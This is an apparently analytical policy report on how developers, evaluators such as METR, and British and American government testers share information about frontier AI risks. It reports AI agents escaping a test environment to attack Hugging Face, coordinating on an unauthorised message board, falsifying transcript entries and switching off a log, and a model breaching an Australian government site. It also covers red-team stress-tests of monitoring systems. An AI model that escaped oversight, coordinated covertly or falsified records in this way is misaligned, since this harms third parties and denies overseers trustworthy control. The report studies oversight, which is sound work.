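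| Summit in Shenzhen, November 19 | Humans must take part in any military decision that uses SI | The two countries should coordinate more on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control |

The Chinese account of the New York talks comes from the commerce ministry, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts on the Washington summit. The American account of the Shenzhen meeting comes from a television interview with Bessent, described in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account of that meeting is in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

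The military understanding is the least certain part. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the Shenzhen talks included it. Like the engineer's phone call, it may leave little record.

The incident channel may not be operating yet. Bessent said on November 10 that he also expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing models before release, but warned that their interests "will not always coincide", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by Taiwan's United Daily News, gave November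 27 as the date of the next dialogue. By early December, neither government appeared to have published an account of that meeting or of any alert.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to require companies at home to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He gives the example of an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites in either country. American officials can warn Beijing only about incidents they know of, and California doesn't have to pass developers' incident reports to the federal government. If a report failed to get through at any stage, it would look to Beijing as if the US had deliberately stayed silent.

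Triolo also said the channel's survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A developer might hesitate to tell Washington about a weakness in its model if it feared Washington would tell Beijing. The two governments could reduce this fear by agreeing that an alert need only describe the harm and how the other side should respond, not how the model works.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the United States and China need a habit of talking before an emergency. Their armed forces already have one to some extent. In November alone, a working group on crisis communications met for two days in Washington, and another on avoiding unsafe encounters at sea and in the air met for three days in Shanghai (*US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, The Korea Times, 2026). Even so, disagreements within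 the US administration were slowing progress on a planned memorandum on preventing accidents.

For AI, much more depends on the two presidents. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump's term ends in January 2029. If the two countries have by then appointed technical staff who know each other and have practised sending alerts, the channel would continue unless a new president decided to shut it down. Otherwise, it could lapse because nobody in the new administration knows whom to call.

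## Evidence from AI: developers, their rivals and private evaluators

Private evaluators depend on personal contacts at least as much as diplomats do, because no treaty or statute gives them a right of access. METR, the research organisation that reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage, has worked with most of the leading developers, on terms that varied between evaluations. Its published accounts are some of the best evidence of what evaluators learn through these relationships, although METR's staff wrote them knowing they would need the same companies' cooperation again.

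### How a private evaluator gains access

Either the developer or the evaluator can make the first approach. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked METR to look into it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Earlier that year, METR had organised its own assessment of four developers and persuaded them to take part.

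The arrangements used to be looser. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an early statement that METR had piloted informal evaluations with Anthropic, OpenAI and others and had received some non-public access and computing credits, but had no formal arrangements or commitments to future access. Other evaluators had less than this; in a comment on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, someone from SecureBio, which wanted to test models for biological risks before their release, wrote that it was up to each company to arrange such tests.

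Lawyers now take part in arranging some evaluations. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) announced that it had advised METR on structuring and negotiating the four-company assessment. METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025 under a standard non-disclosure agreement.

METR does not take payment from developers for its assessments, but it accepts free credits for using their models. It used about $400,000 of these credits in the investigation that OpenAI requested. That is less than 1 percent of the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR raised in the six months to August 2026, so METR could manage without the credits, but it could not have bought the records it was investigating from anyone else.

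If a developer declines next time, METR has no remedy, and developers' published safety frameworks would rarely help. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these documents against 65 criteria and found a median score of 18 percent. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions. A company that promises to consult outside evaluators "as appropriate" can decide not to consult them without breaking its promise.

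Outsiders may not even hear of a refusal. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) covers METR's relationships with developers as well as the developers' secrets, and warns staff against confirming that they *don't* have access to something, because the listener could work out the rest by elimination. California's requirement that large developers publish the extent of outside assessors' involvement partly addresses this, because readers can notice when an evaluator no longer appears in a developer's reports and ask why.

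### What METR saw and what it published

Some evaluators review a developer's tests instead of running their own. In 2025, METR and other outside reviewers read materials from OpenAI's safety experiments on its gpt-oss models, then met OpenAI's researchers to ask for clarification. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) reports 17 recommendations, six of which METR marked as highly urgent. Seven of the 17 were about getting the models to show their full abilities, and six proposed additional tests.

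Several recommendations concerned one biology test, ProtocolQA. An earlier OpenAI model had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology evaluations, so a poor measurement on this one could have hidden an important change. Someone who has read only the published report is unlikely to give a developer's staff such specific criticism. METR later published its recommendations, so outsiders could see what the reviewers had asked for as well as the fact that OpenAI had consulted them.

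OpenAI shared sensitive information with METR for the GPT-5 evaluation, and its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of the report and added that none of the other reports on its website had needed such approval. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, later listed the omissions in an online discussion: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI. He said none of them affected the conclusions.

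According to the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's study of the risk that AI agents inside a developer act against its wishes. They let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company before publishing a joint one. The companies could decide which non-public evidence the public report disclosed but, METR wrote, "had no editorial control".

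| | GPT-5 evaluation, 2025 | Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | Hugging Face investigation, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers | OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | OpenAI |
| What METR saw | The model and sensitive information about it | Internal models, their reasoning and non-public evidence | About 1,300 records of agents' work and 1.2 million entries from their message board |
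| What developers controlled | Approval of the whole text | Release of non-public evidence | Redaction of non-public information, except the scope and terms |
| What METR said about omissions | No effect on its conclusions | None important, except where noted | None important, except where noted |

For the Frontier Risk Report, four companies gave METR access to their internal models, although they had less control over the text than OpenAI had over the GPT-5 report. Developers will therefore sometimes share sensitive information without a veto over publication. METR may have had a stronger bargaining position by then, because a developer that stayed out of a joint assessment would have been conspicuous. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that assessing a whole company periodically is more promising for this kind of risk than assessing one model at its release. Periodic assessments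 would also give METR's staff and the developers a reason to keep talking between releases.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. On July 28, METR published a list of questions that outside investigators should answer after such an incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted independent researchers to investigate the most serious cases, or at least review the company's own investigation. OpenAI and METR reached an agreement the next day.

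Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out the investigation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

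The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question, and the other six resembled ones on METR's list.

The agreement excluded other questions from METR's list, including whether the incident was part of a wider pattern and how the behaviour had arisen during training. It also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were. The investigators could therefore examine what the agents had done, but very little of what the company had done. Anyone judging whether OpenAI had been careless would need answers to the excluded questions.

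Within these limits, OpenAI became more open as the work went on. The original plan was for the investigators to spend two days on its premises, using about 285 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators raised questions about the data and noted gaps in their draft reports, OpenAI invited them back for two more two-day visits, and on the third visit it supplied a broader set of 1,196 transcripts. Nine of its researchers talked to them in some depth, and it raised the limit on how fast they could use its models for analysis tenfold.

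Through this contact, the investigators got information that the first plan had not provided for and corrected mistakes. Until their third visit, for example, they thought that one agent's name referred to a phase of a project. But goodwill may not be the only reason OpenAI supplied more data. The investigators had secured the right to describe the scope and terms of their work, so they could have told readers that they had seen only a selection of the data. As in Milgrom's model of the salesman, information is harder to withhold when the audience knows it is missing.

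The investigators could check some of the data OpenAI gave them. They took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. But OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the check wasn't independent. The investigators couldn't collect data from OpenAI's systems themselves or query the model behind most of the activity, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers.

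Over 7 percent of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out that an agent had altered another record without being detected.

Six days was also far too short to read everything, so the investigators delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to a shorter account with the same title by Greenblatt (2026), this model had itself been responsible for roughly 5 percent of the activity. The investigators warned that it made errors, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and might have misled them. They therefore relied on the developer's own product to interpret the developer's records, which limited their independence for reasons unrelated to friendship.

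### Who decided what the public learned

The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 to protect its intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI staff also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response. Even so, the public report was 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own.

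OpenAI wrote in its report that the outside assessment had informed its analysis. The investigators did not see the report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope, so OpenAI's statement does not mean that they endorsed the report.

A footnote in the investigators' report gives unusually direct evidence of how a relationship can affect what investigators disclose to others. They wrote that METR relies on "strong working relationships with companies", and that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These considerations influenced their judgement calls when drafting, editing and redacting the report. They stood by their conclusions, and thanked OpenAI for being very forthcoming.

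The same relationship seems to have increased private sharing and softened what reached the public. Outsiders haven't seen the drafts, so they can't easily tell by how much. Someone who doesn't need future access, such as a regulator, could find out by comparing the private report with the published one.

Readers disagreed about how valuable the investigation was. In comments on the discussion site LessWrong, where a version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* was posted, one critic argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could remove material it disliked and refuse access next time if it disliked the conclusions. The critic wanted investigators to have the same sort of access as America's transport accident investigators, by law if necessary. Another reader thought the team was much too small and the scope much too narrow. Others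 replied that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back, and that the report was far better than having only the company's account.

The narrow scope was probably a bigger problem than the redactions. The investigators had seen each passage that OpenAI removed, so they could judge whether it mattered to their conclusions. But they could not reassure readers about the safeguards, because they had agreed not to assess them.

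### Evaluators who stay at the company

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI developer alongside its staff, instead of visiting for a particular test. An evaluator who was there all year might not have to negotiate access after an incident. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded outside evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would match the commitment.

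A pledge like this still grants only voluntary access. Its value depends on who chooses the evaluators, which systems and meetings they can access, what they may publish, and whether the company can remove them. An evaluator who works in the company's offices but has no right to publish would mainly advise the company.

The closest thing to progress by November was an exercise that METR described on October 22. One of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks stress-testing the system OpenAI uses to detect misbehaviour by its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. This isn't much evidence that the pledges changed anything, because METR had reported a very similar exercise at Anthropic in March, six months before the pledges. Charnock and colleagues identify the tester in that exercise as David Rein.

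If an incident lasts one week and is equally likely to begin in any week of the year, a single three-week visit will also overlap with it only about 8 percent of the time. And staff can prepare for a visit, as American nursing homes did when they expected an inspection.

Continuous presence would help most with internal use. An embedded evaluator would know which records existed and whom to ask for them. METR and OpenAI reached their agreement on July 29, more than two weeks after the attack. An embedded evaluator could have started asking questions within days, before staff had settled on an explanation or overwritten any data. Engineers might also mention problems over lunch that they would never put in writing, much as safety directors at coal mines took inspectors aside.

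The argument against it is that people who spend every day together may come to see things the same way, as some of the bank examiners in New York apparently did. An evaluator who eats with the engineers may hear more but find it harder to write a report that embarrasses them. Pairing people from two organisations, as METR and Redwood did in October, could help because each person might notice if the other became too lenient. It would help less if both organisations feared losing access to the same company.

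An evaluator may not need to be embedded in a developer to have frequent contact with it. Between September 22 and November 5, METR published an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. Staff at the two organisations were presumably in touch through much of the autumn, even though METR's staff still went back to their own office.

### Confidential review and its effect on public debate

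Nearly all of this access depends on a promise of confidentiality. Charnock and colleagues, drawing on Homewood and co-authors (2025), recommend giving summaries to the public and sensitive details to trusted third parties, under non-disclosure agreements where necessary. The idea is that developers will share with a reviewer in confidence what they would never publish.

Some reasons for secrecy are good. Details of how a company monitors its models could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, evade the monitoring. The share of computing power that goes to internal models could reveal a new training run to competitors long before release. A less respectable reason, which Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, is that a company might fear public or regulatory scrutiny if people knew how little human oversight its models had. A confidentiality agreement can protect the company from that scrutiny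 as effectively as it protects the monitoring system from attackers.

Secrecy also restricts what the best-informed people can say. Under METR's policy, staff should not comment on developers using non-public information. They may say that a developer's published safety policy lacks something METR recommends. Outside official communications, they should not say that no company is close to having some capability, because listeners might guess that they had inside knowledge. If a developer's executive made a misleading claim on television, a METR employee who knew from non-public information that it was misleading would normally have to keep quiet. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews.

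These precautions make sense for an organisation that several competitors have to trust, but they make METR a less effective broker between them. Only the researchers working on an evaluation can see what an unreleased model wrote, and they refer to the model by an animal codename. If two teams at METR found the same fault in models from two developers, neither team might realise that the developers shared the problem.

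The Frontier Risk Report partly avoided this because the four companies had agreed to a joint study. It documented dozens of incidents across the industry, according to The Decoder, so readers could see that more than one developer's agents had misbehaved. On September 30, METR's president, Chris Painter, was able to submit written testimony to the US Senate about the Hugging Face incident and patterns across the industry. Confidential review can therefore still give the public some information, but the companies influence which of the underlying facts are released.

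METR's statements about redactions are a sensible compromise, because they let readers know whether anything important to the conclusions is missing without revealing the confidential information. They work only if readers trust METR's judgement about what is important, and METR has admitted that its relationships with companies can affect other judgements about a report.

### Warnings between competitors

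Developers can also tell each other about problems directly. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about risks specific to advanced AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories:

- Vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws, such as ways to get around a model's safeguards or corrupt its training data.
- Threats of unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, including who might attack and how.
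- Capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The Nanchang experiment suggests that members will share information in the first two categories fairly readily, because a warning about an attack reveals little about the sender's products. Information in the third category is more sensitive, because a developer that tells its competitors an unreleased model is alarmingly good at finding software flaws also reveals how far ahead it is.

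None of the three categories is specifically about a developer's own mistakes. The model that switched off its log might count as an autonomous capability, but a monitoring system that failed to notice for a month would fit less well. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists sharing incidents and near misses as a separate form of cooperation between developers, which could stop one company from repeating another's error.

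It is difficult to tell how well the agreement works. Felstead noted in 2025 that very few details about how members shared information were public. The Forum published a progress update in February 2026, but a count of warnings would not show whether the agreement was working. The number could rise because members trust each other more, because attacks are more common, or because members are passing on information their competitors already have. A better measure would be how often a warning led another member to find and fix a problem it had missed.

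Companies also worry about antitrust law, which stops competitors from colluding at their customers' expense. Felstead discusses the risk that cooperation on safety could look like an agreement to restrict output, fix prices, divide up markets or exchange commercially sensitive information. For example, an agreement between developers to pause whenever a model crossed a danger threshold might prevent a disaster, but it would also be an agreement to delay competing products. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors until 2024. That year, Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on what cooperation on safety the law allows.

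Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust lawsuit can deter companies from sharing information, even if they would win, and proposes clearer guidance and legal safe harbours. This is reasonable, although antitrust law is also a convenient excuse for a company that doesn't want to admit to a problem. Experience with information sharing in cybersecurity suggests that a safe harbour alone might not lead companies to admit to many more problems.

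Antitrust concerns also seem much weaker for some warnings than for others. OpenAI researchers told METR's investigators that the models in the Hugging Face attack had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, and other companies' agents have done the same. If OpenAI had suggested in May that competitors check whether their agents were secretly communicating, it would have revealed nothing about prices, customers or release dates. An engineer could have sent the warning in two sentences to someone she knew at each company, if her employer was willing to let competitors know it had the problem.

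## Evidence from AI: developers and government bodies

Like METR, government testers need a developer's permission, but they also work for ministers, who can change what testers see and whom they tell. In 2026, the White House asked American developers to keep new models from AISI until US officials had tested them, and CAISI stopped publishing its results.

### How government testers gained access

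Britain created AISI in 2023, and developers have voluntarily let it test their models since then. The American institute that became CAISI reached its first two agreements in 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST, its parent agency, announced that the institute would work closely with AISI to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Google, Microsoft and xAI later agreed to let US officials review their models before release, according to Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*. CAISI had reportedly completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. AISI has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*.

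Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company's relationship with these two government bodies grew from consultations into continuing access to its systems at several stages of development. Anthropic gave the testers early versions of the filters that block dangerous requests, models with no safeguards at all, internal documents on how the safeguards worked, and details of weaknesses it had already found. At critical times, the two sides communicated daily. One weakness the testers found led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of just patching them.

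Anthropic thought that single evaluations were useful, but that people found more complex problems when they kept working together, because the testers came to know the system well. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that Anthropic and OpenAI supplied non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

This is fairly good evidence that repeated contact can increase private sharing. A list of known weaknesses is adverse information, and a developer would be foolish to give it to testers it didn't trust. Anthropic benefited too, because officials with expertise in cybersecurity and intelligence attacked its safeguards and told it what they found. Wilson and Vespa's participants told the truth when they got a similar share of the gains. But Anthropic chose which weaknesses to describe, and its engineers had already repaired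 them or were working on them. We can't tell from its account whether it would have been as open about a problem it didn't know how to fix.

### A government that can punish as well as test

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees in the United States, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. The department cited a security concern but didn't say what it was. It later emerged that someone had found a narrow way around the models' safeguards.

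In a letter published in August, five senators complained to the administration that the department and Anthropic had negotiated outside public view for 18 days before the department lifted the last restrictions (U.S. Senate, 2026). OpenAI had also limited access to its new GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic sought to end the dispute by tightening its safeguards and offering the US government expanded early access.

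Private sharing therefore increased, but it wasn't very voluntary, since the company offered access to get its products back on the market. Ayres and Braithwaite thought a regulator could hardly ever use a sanction as drastic as closing a company down, but the Commerce Department used something close to it within a few days of the models' release, without trying milder penalties first.

The senators didn't say who had found the weakness, so CAISI's testers may have had nothing to do with it. But an engineer who phones a tester at CAISI now has reason to wonder whether her call could lead another part of the same department to shut down her employer's product. Her employer might respond by telling officials about weaknesses sooner, so that they don't hear from someone else, or it might just as well tell her to stop calling.

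### The model AISI did not receive

Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords on June 16 that Britain's AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release. But on September 1, Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.1, without letting AISI test it. According to ITPro, this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. The model had relaxed safeguards and was available only to approved partners.

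AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, discussed the omission when he wrote to Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs Parliament's Business and Trade Committee. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes him saying that AISI was "in daily conversation with industry partners, including Anthropic". Mint quotes another passage, in which he said that AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test models that were large advances in capability. For example, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, which was also in early September.

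Later that month, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to AISI until US officials had tested them. The reported request could explain Anthropic's decision, but the evidence for this explanation is weaker than some reports implied.

| Claim | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release | De Zoete's letter to Byrne |
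| No organisation outside the United States had the model | Anthropic's statement, repeated in the letter |
| The White House asked both companies to let US officials test first | Politico's sources, and a British official who confirmed it to Bloomberg |
| This was already US policy for every new frontier model | An unnamed senior US official |
| The request was the reason AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 | Inference |

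Business Standard, which carried Bloomberg's report, noted that Anthropic had not explained why it withheld the model. Its statement that only American organisations had access did not include a reason. Mint wrote that Anthropic "appears" to have followed the White House's request, but Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, stated as fact that a White House order had prompted Anthropic's decision.

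Butcher and Stan both place the White House's request in September, but any test before a release on September 1 would have taken place in August. The request can therefore explain the omission only if officials had made it earlier, perhaps informally. The US official's claim that the policy covered every new frontier model suggests that they had. But AISI did test GPT-6 Astra, so the policy either allowed British testing once the Americans had finished or wasn't as strict as he implied.

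Anthropic may also have made the decision itself. It had recently had to switch off two models because foreigners could use them, and its lawyers might well have wanted to keep a model with relaxed safeguards inside the United States. According to the Financial Times, British officials instead attributed the decision to a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. OpenAI let AISI test Astra at about the same time, which is some evidence against that explanation.

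Frequent contact is a poor measure of access. People at AISI and Anthropic were talking every day, but AISI still didn't get access to Mythos 5.1. Their conversations may have been useful in other ways, and someone at Anthropic may have described how the model had performed in tests, but AISI's testers could have learned much more by using it themselves.

### How Britain recovered its access

On October 12, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would keep testing the most powerful models before their release. The Telegraph had reported a day earlier that the White House had changed its mind after Narayan lobbied behind the scenes. Narayan partly credited a recent summit with King Charles that brought together ministers and technology executives. Stan reports that when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone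 else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Informal relationships seem to have helped, but these were between politicians. AISI's testers could not have reversed a White House decision, however good their relationships with Anthropic's engineers. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) had made a similar point in July, after the export controls showed how quickly a decision abroad could affect Britain.

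OpenAI evidently either restored its cooperation with AISI or never withdrew it. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, and OpenAI released the model in mid-November. The results, published on December 1, cover only OpenAI's models, so they don't show whether Anthropic has resumed sharing its models.

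### What AISI tells ministers, Parliament and the public

AISI shared much of what it learned from this last test, a simulated attack on a company network. It had spent five months building the network with a security firm, without deliberately leaving any way in, and had expected no public model to complete the test in 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts it finished. AISI also disclosed the test's flaws, including a wrongly configured router that its own review had missed.

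The AI Security Institute (AISI) report *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't apply to the versions the public uses. OpenAI made the same point in its defence. AISI gave the findings to the prime minister before publishing them, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. It published them 18 days after the test ended and about two weeks after the model's release.

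This is a good example of an evaluator that depends on voluntary access passing on what it learned. But a result like this is also good publicity for the model's capabilities, so it is less embarrassing to OpenAI than it might seem. A better test would be whether AISI published a finding that a released model's safeguards didn't work and that OpenAI had been slow to fix them.

Parliament had more trouble getting information. In July 2026, Byrne's committee asked to meet AISI as part of an inquiry into AI and the future of the workforce. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months and that AISI had then proposed a date when MPs would be away. He wrote that this was not how public institutions should work with Parliament.

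AISI talked to developers daily while a committee of MPs waited until September for a date. Developers can withdraw AISI's access at any time, so its staff have an obvious reason to answer them promptly. The staff have less to lose by keeping a committee waiting, although that can change if its chair publishes a letter about the delay. The delay may have been a scheduling problem, and it doesn't show that AISI was hiding anything.

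### CAISI stops publishing

CAISI had a much less stable year. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, reportedly because of his ties to Anthropic. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has been acting director since. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), which carries Associated Press reporting, describes these changes but doesn't give a reason for the firing. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

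In the reporting model, if a developer's contact had a 50% chance of leaving each period, the largest loss the developer would accept in order to report would fall from 9.5 to about 0.45, and it would volunteer almost no damaging information. Losing a director probably has a smaller effect, because an engineer is more likely to phone a tester she has worked with than the director. But ABC News also mentions other departures from CAISI.

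CAISI used to publish some of its evaluations. One, published in September 2025, found shortcomings and risks in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, cited it in a June letter about the value of government testing. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI didn't need the company's cooperation and had no relationship with it to protect. It would have been harder to publish similar findings about an American developer that had privately supplied an unreleased model.

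By August 2026, CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress were asking why. In the autumn it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage CAISI. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office.

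Cairncross's office had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models from AISI. If these reports are right, he helped run one evaluator while his office decided when AISI, its British counterpart, could see the same models. He may have had good security reasons for wanting American testers to go first, but this gave him a lot of influence over what the rest of the world could learn.

Critics told the Associated Press they feared officials might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money. Either could affect what developers share privately. A developer would value a tester more if the tester could get it a quick answer from the White House, so v might rise. But the developer would also be sharing information with people who could restrict its product, so k would rise too. Without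 published reports, outsiders can't tell whether developers now show CAISI more or less than before.

OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. It may find the testing useful, and it may also prefer a tester it can work with to a regulator that can fine it. The request doesn't show that OpenAI was glad published reports had stopped, because a developer with nothing to fear from them would have as much reason to ask for more funding.

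The rules for this testing are also partly secret. An executive order provides for a voluntary review of advanced models before their release. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that by early September the administration had prepared an AI security framework but declined to publish it, and that organisations from both left and right had written to ask for its publication.

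In their August letter, the five senators asked what legal authority officials relied on when they told a company to change a model, "formally or informally", under threat of export controls. They also asked how the administration recorded these requests to comply with public records laws. An official who phones a developer and asks it to weaken one of its model's abilities may prevent real harm, but if nobody writes down the request, neither Congress nor later officials will know what the developer agreed to.

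### Staff who move between companies and government

Some of the technical staff AISI hired from American developers came for a "tour of duty" (tomsmilton, *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, 2026). People have also moved from government to developers. Rishi Sunak, who was prime minister when Britain created AISI, sought official advice in 2025 on becoming a paid senior adviser to Anthropic (ACOBA, *Business Appointment Application*, 2025).

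Matt Clifford, a former adviser to the prime minister on AI, was chair of ARIA, a government research agency, when Anthropic gave him a senior international role in September 2026. The government reportedly let him keep both jobs at first, and Anthropic said he would take no part in ARIA's dealings with the company. He resigned from ARIA within a week.

In the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), Byrne asked when Clifford had told the government about the job, how officials had assessed the conflict of interest, and whether they would publish the assessment. Byrne also objected that the responsible department hadn't told his committee directly about the resignation.

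Anthropic hired one of the best-connected people in British AI policy in the same week that it left AISI out of its testing of Mythos 5.1. This suggests that knowing people at the top of a developer isn't enough to secure access when the company has a strong commercial or legal reason to withhold a model. It doesn't show that such contacts are useless, because Clifford might have helped to restore AISI's access later, or he might have had no involvement.

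The firing of CAISI's director shows another drawback of the revolving door. If he was fired for his ties to Anthropic, the background that would have helped him get information from that developer made him unacceptable to the administration. Rival developers might also have worried that he would favour his old contacts. An agency that hires from several companies, as AISI did, has some protection against this, because no single company's former employees control what it learns.

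Former officials can also say things in public that serving officials can't. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that AI companies' security would not prevent an adversarial country from stealing their models. He didn't name a company or describe a specific weakness. This is limited onward disclosure, but it gives the public a well-informed opinion that AISI's current staff, who need the companies' cooperation, would find harder to express.

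Funding also creates ties between governments and developers. In October 2026, the British government announced another £120 million for AISI and a new laboratory to detect biological threats, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models, and that Clifford welcomed the laboratory on Anthropic's behalf. The credits go to the laboratory, not AISI, but ministers who want that support to continue may be less keen for AISI to embarrass the companies.

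### OpenAI's late notice to Australia

It is easier for a developer to give a model to a tester than to tell a government that the model has broken into one of its computers. In September 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. According to AFP, the website held health statistics, and the model had got past safeguards during its training.

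The model reportedly gained access on June 18. OpenAI found out in August and told the Australian government on September 10. If these dates are right, the government learned of the intrusion 84 days after it happened and 10 to 40 days after OpenAI did. Albanese told the public about two weeks later.

The first part of this delay came from a failure of detection, and trust between OpenAI and Australian officials would not have shortened it. The second part came from a failure to share information. OpenAI may have wanted to establish what the model had done before alarming a foreign government, and taking a few days to do so is reasonable. Several weeks is harder to justify, because Australian officials could have used the time to check their systems and preserve their records.

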